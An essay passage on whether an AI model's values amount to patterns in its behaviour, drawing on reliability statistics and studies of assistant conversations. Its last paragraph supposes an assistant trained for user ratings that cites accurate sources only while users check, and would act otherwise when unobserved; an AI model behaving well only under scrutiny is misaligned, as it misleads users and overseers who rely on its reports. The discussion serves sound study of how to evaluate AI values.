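If the correlation between one act and another, r, is 0.10, the average of 50 acts has a reliability of 0.85. Suppose the disposition behind those acts has a true correlation of 0.60 with how important someone considers benevolence. A researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.19 with a single act but 0.55 with the average of 50. A value can therefore correlate weakly with single acts and still correlate strongly with behaviour over a lifetime.

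The view is appealing when applied to AI assistants, because most of what they do is write. Refusing a request or giving a balanced summary of a dispute is behaviour, so in this sense the demonstrated values in Anthropic's study of real conversations are patterns in what Claude did. If the labels are reliable, a researcher who holds this view can claim that an assistant's replies expressed caution in a given share of conversations, that one model did so more often than another, and that the same model will probably continue to do so with similar users and requests. These claims don't require a theory of what happens inside the model.

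The view doesn't support claims about conduct that nobody sampled. A model that shows a pattern in chat replies may behave differently when it runs a company's accounts. The view also doesn't imply that every value expressed in a text is a value of its author. Someone who takes conduct seriously will count a prayer written on request as an act of compliance, and will judge the model in Google's training run by its solutions, whatever its reasoning contained.

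A remaining question is whether the reason behind a pattern of behaviour matters. Suppose two assistants have cited accurate sources in every conversation so far, one because its training favoured accuracy and the other because its training favoured high ratings from users, who happened to check the sources. Someone who equates values with patterns of behaviour would reply that the assistants do behave differently, because they would differ in what they do for a user who never checks. That seems right, but only a test with users who don't check could reveal this difference, so someone with this view needs the same evidence as everyone else.
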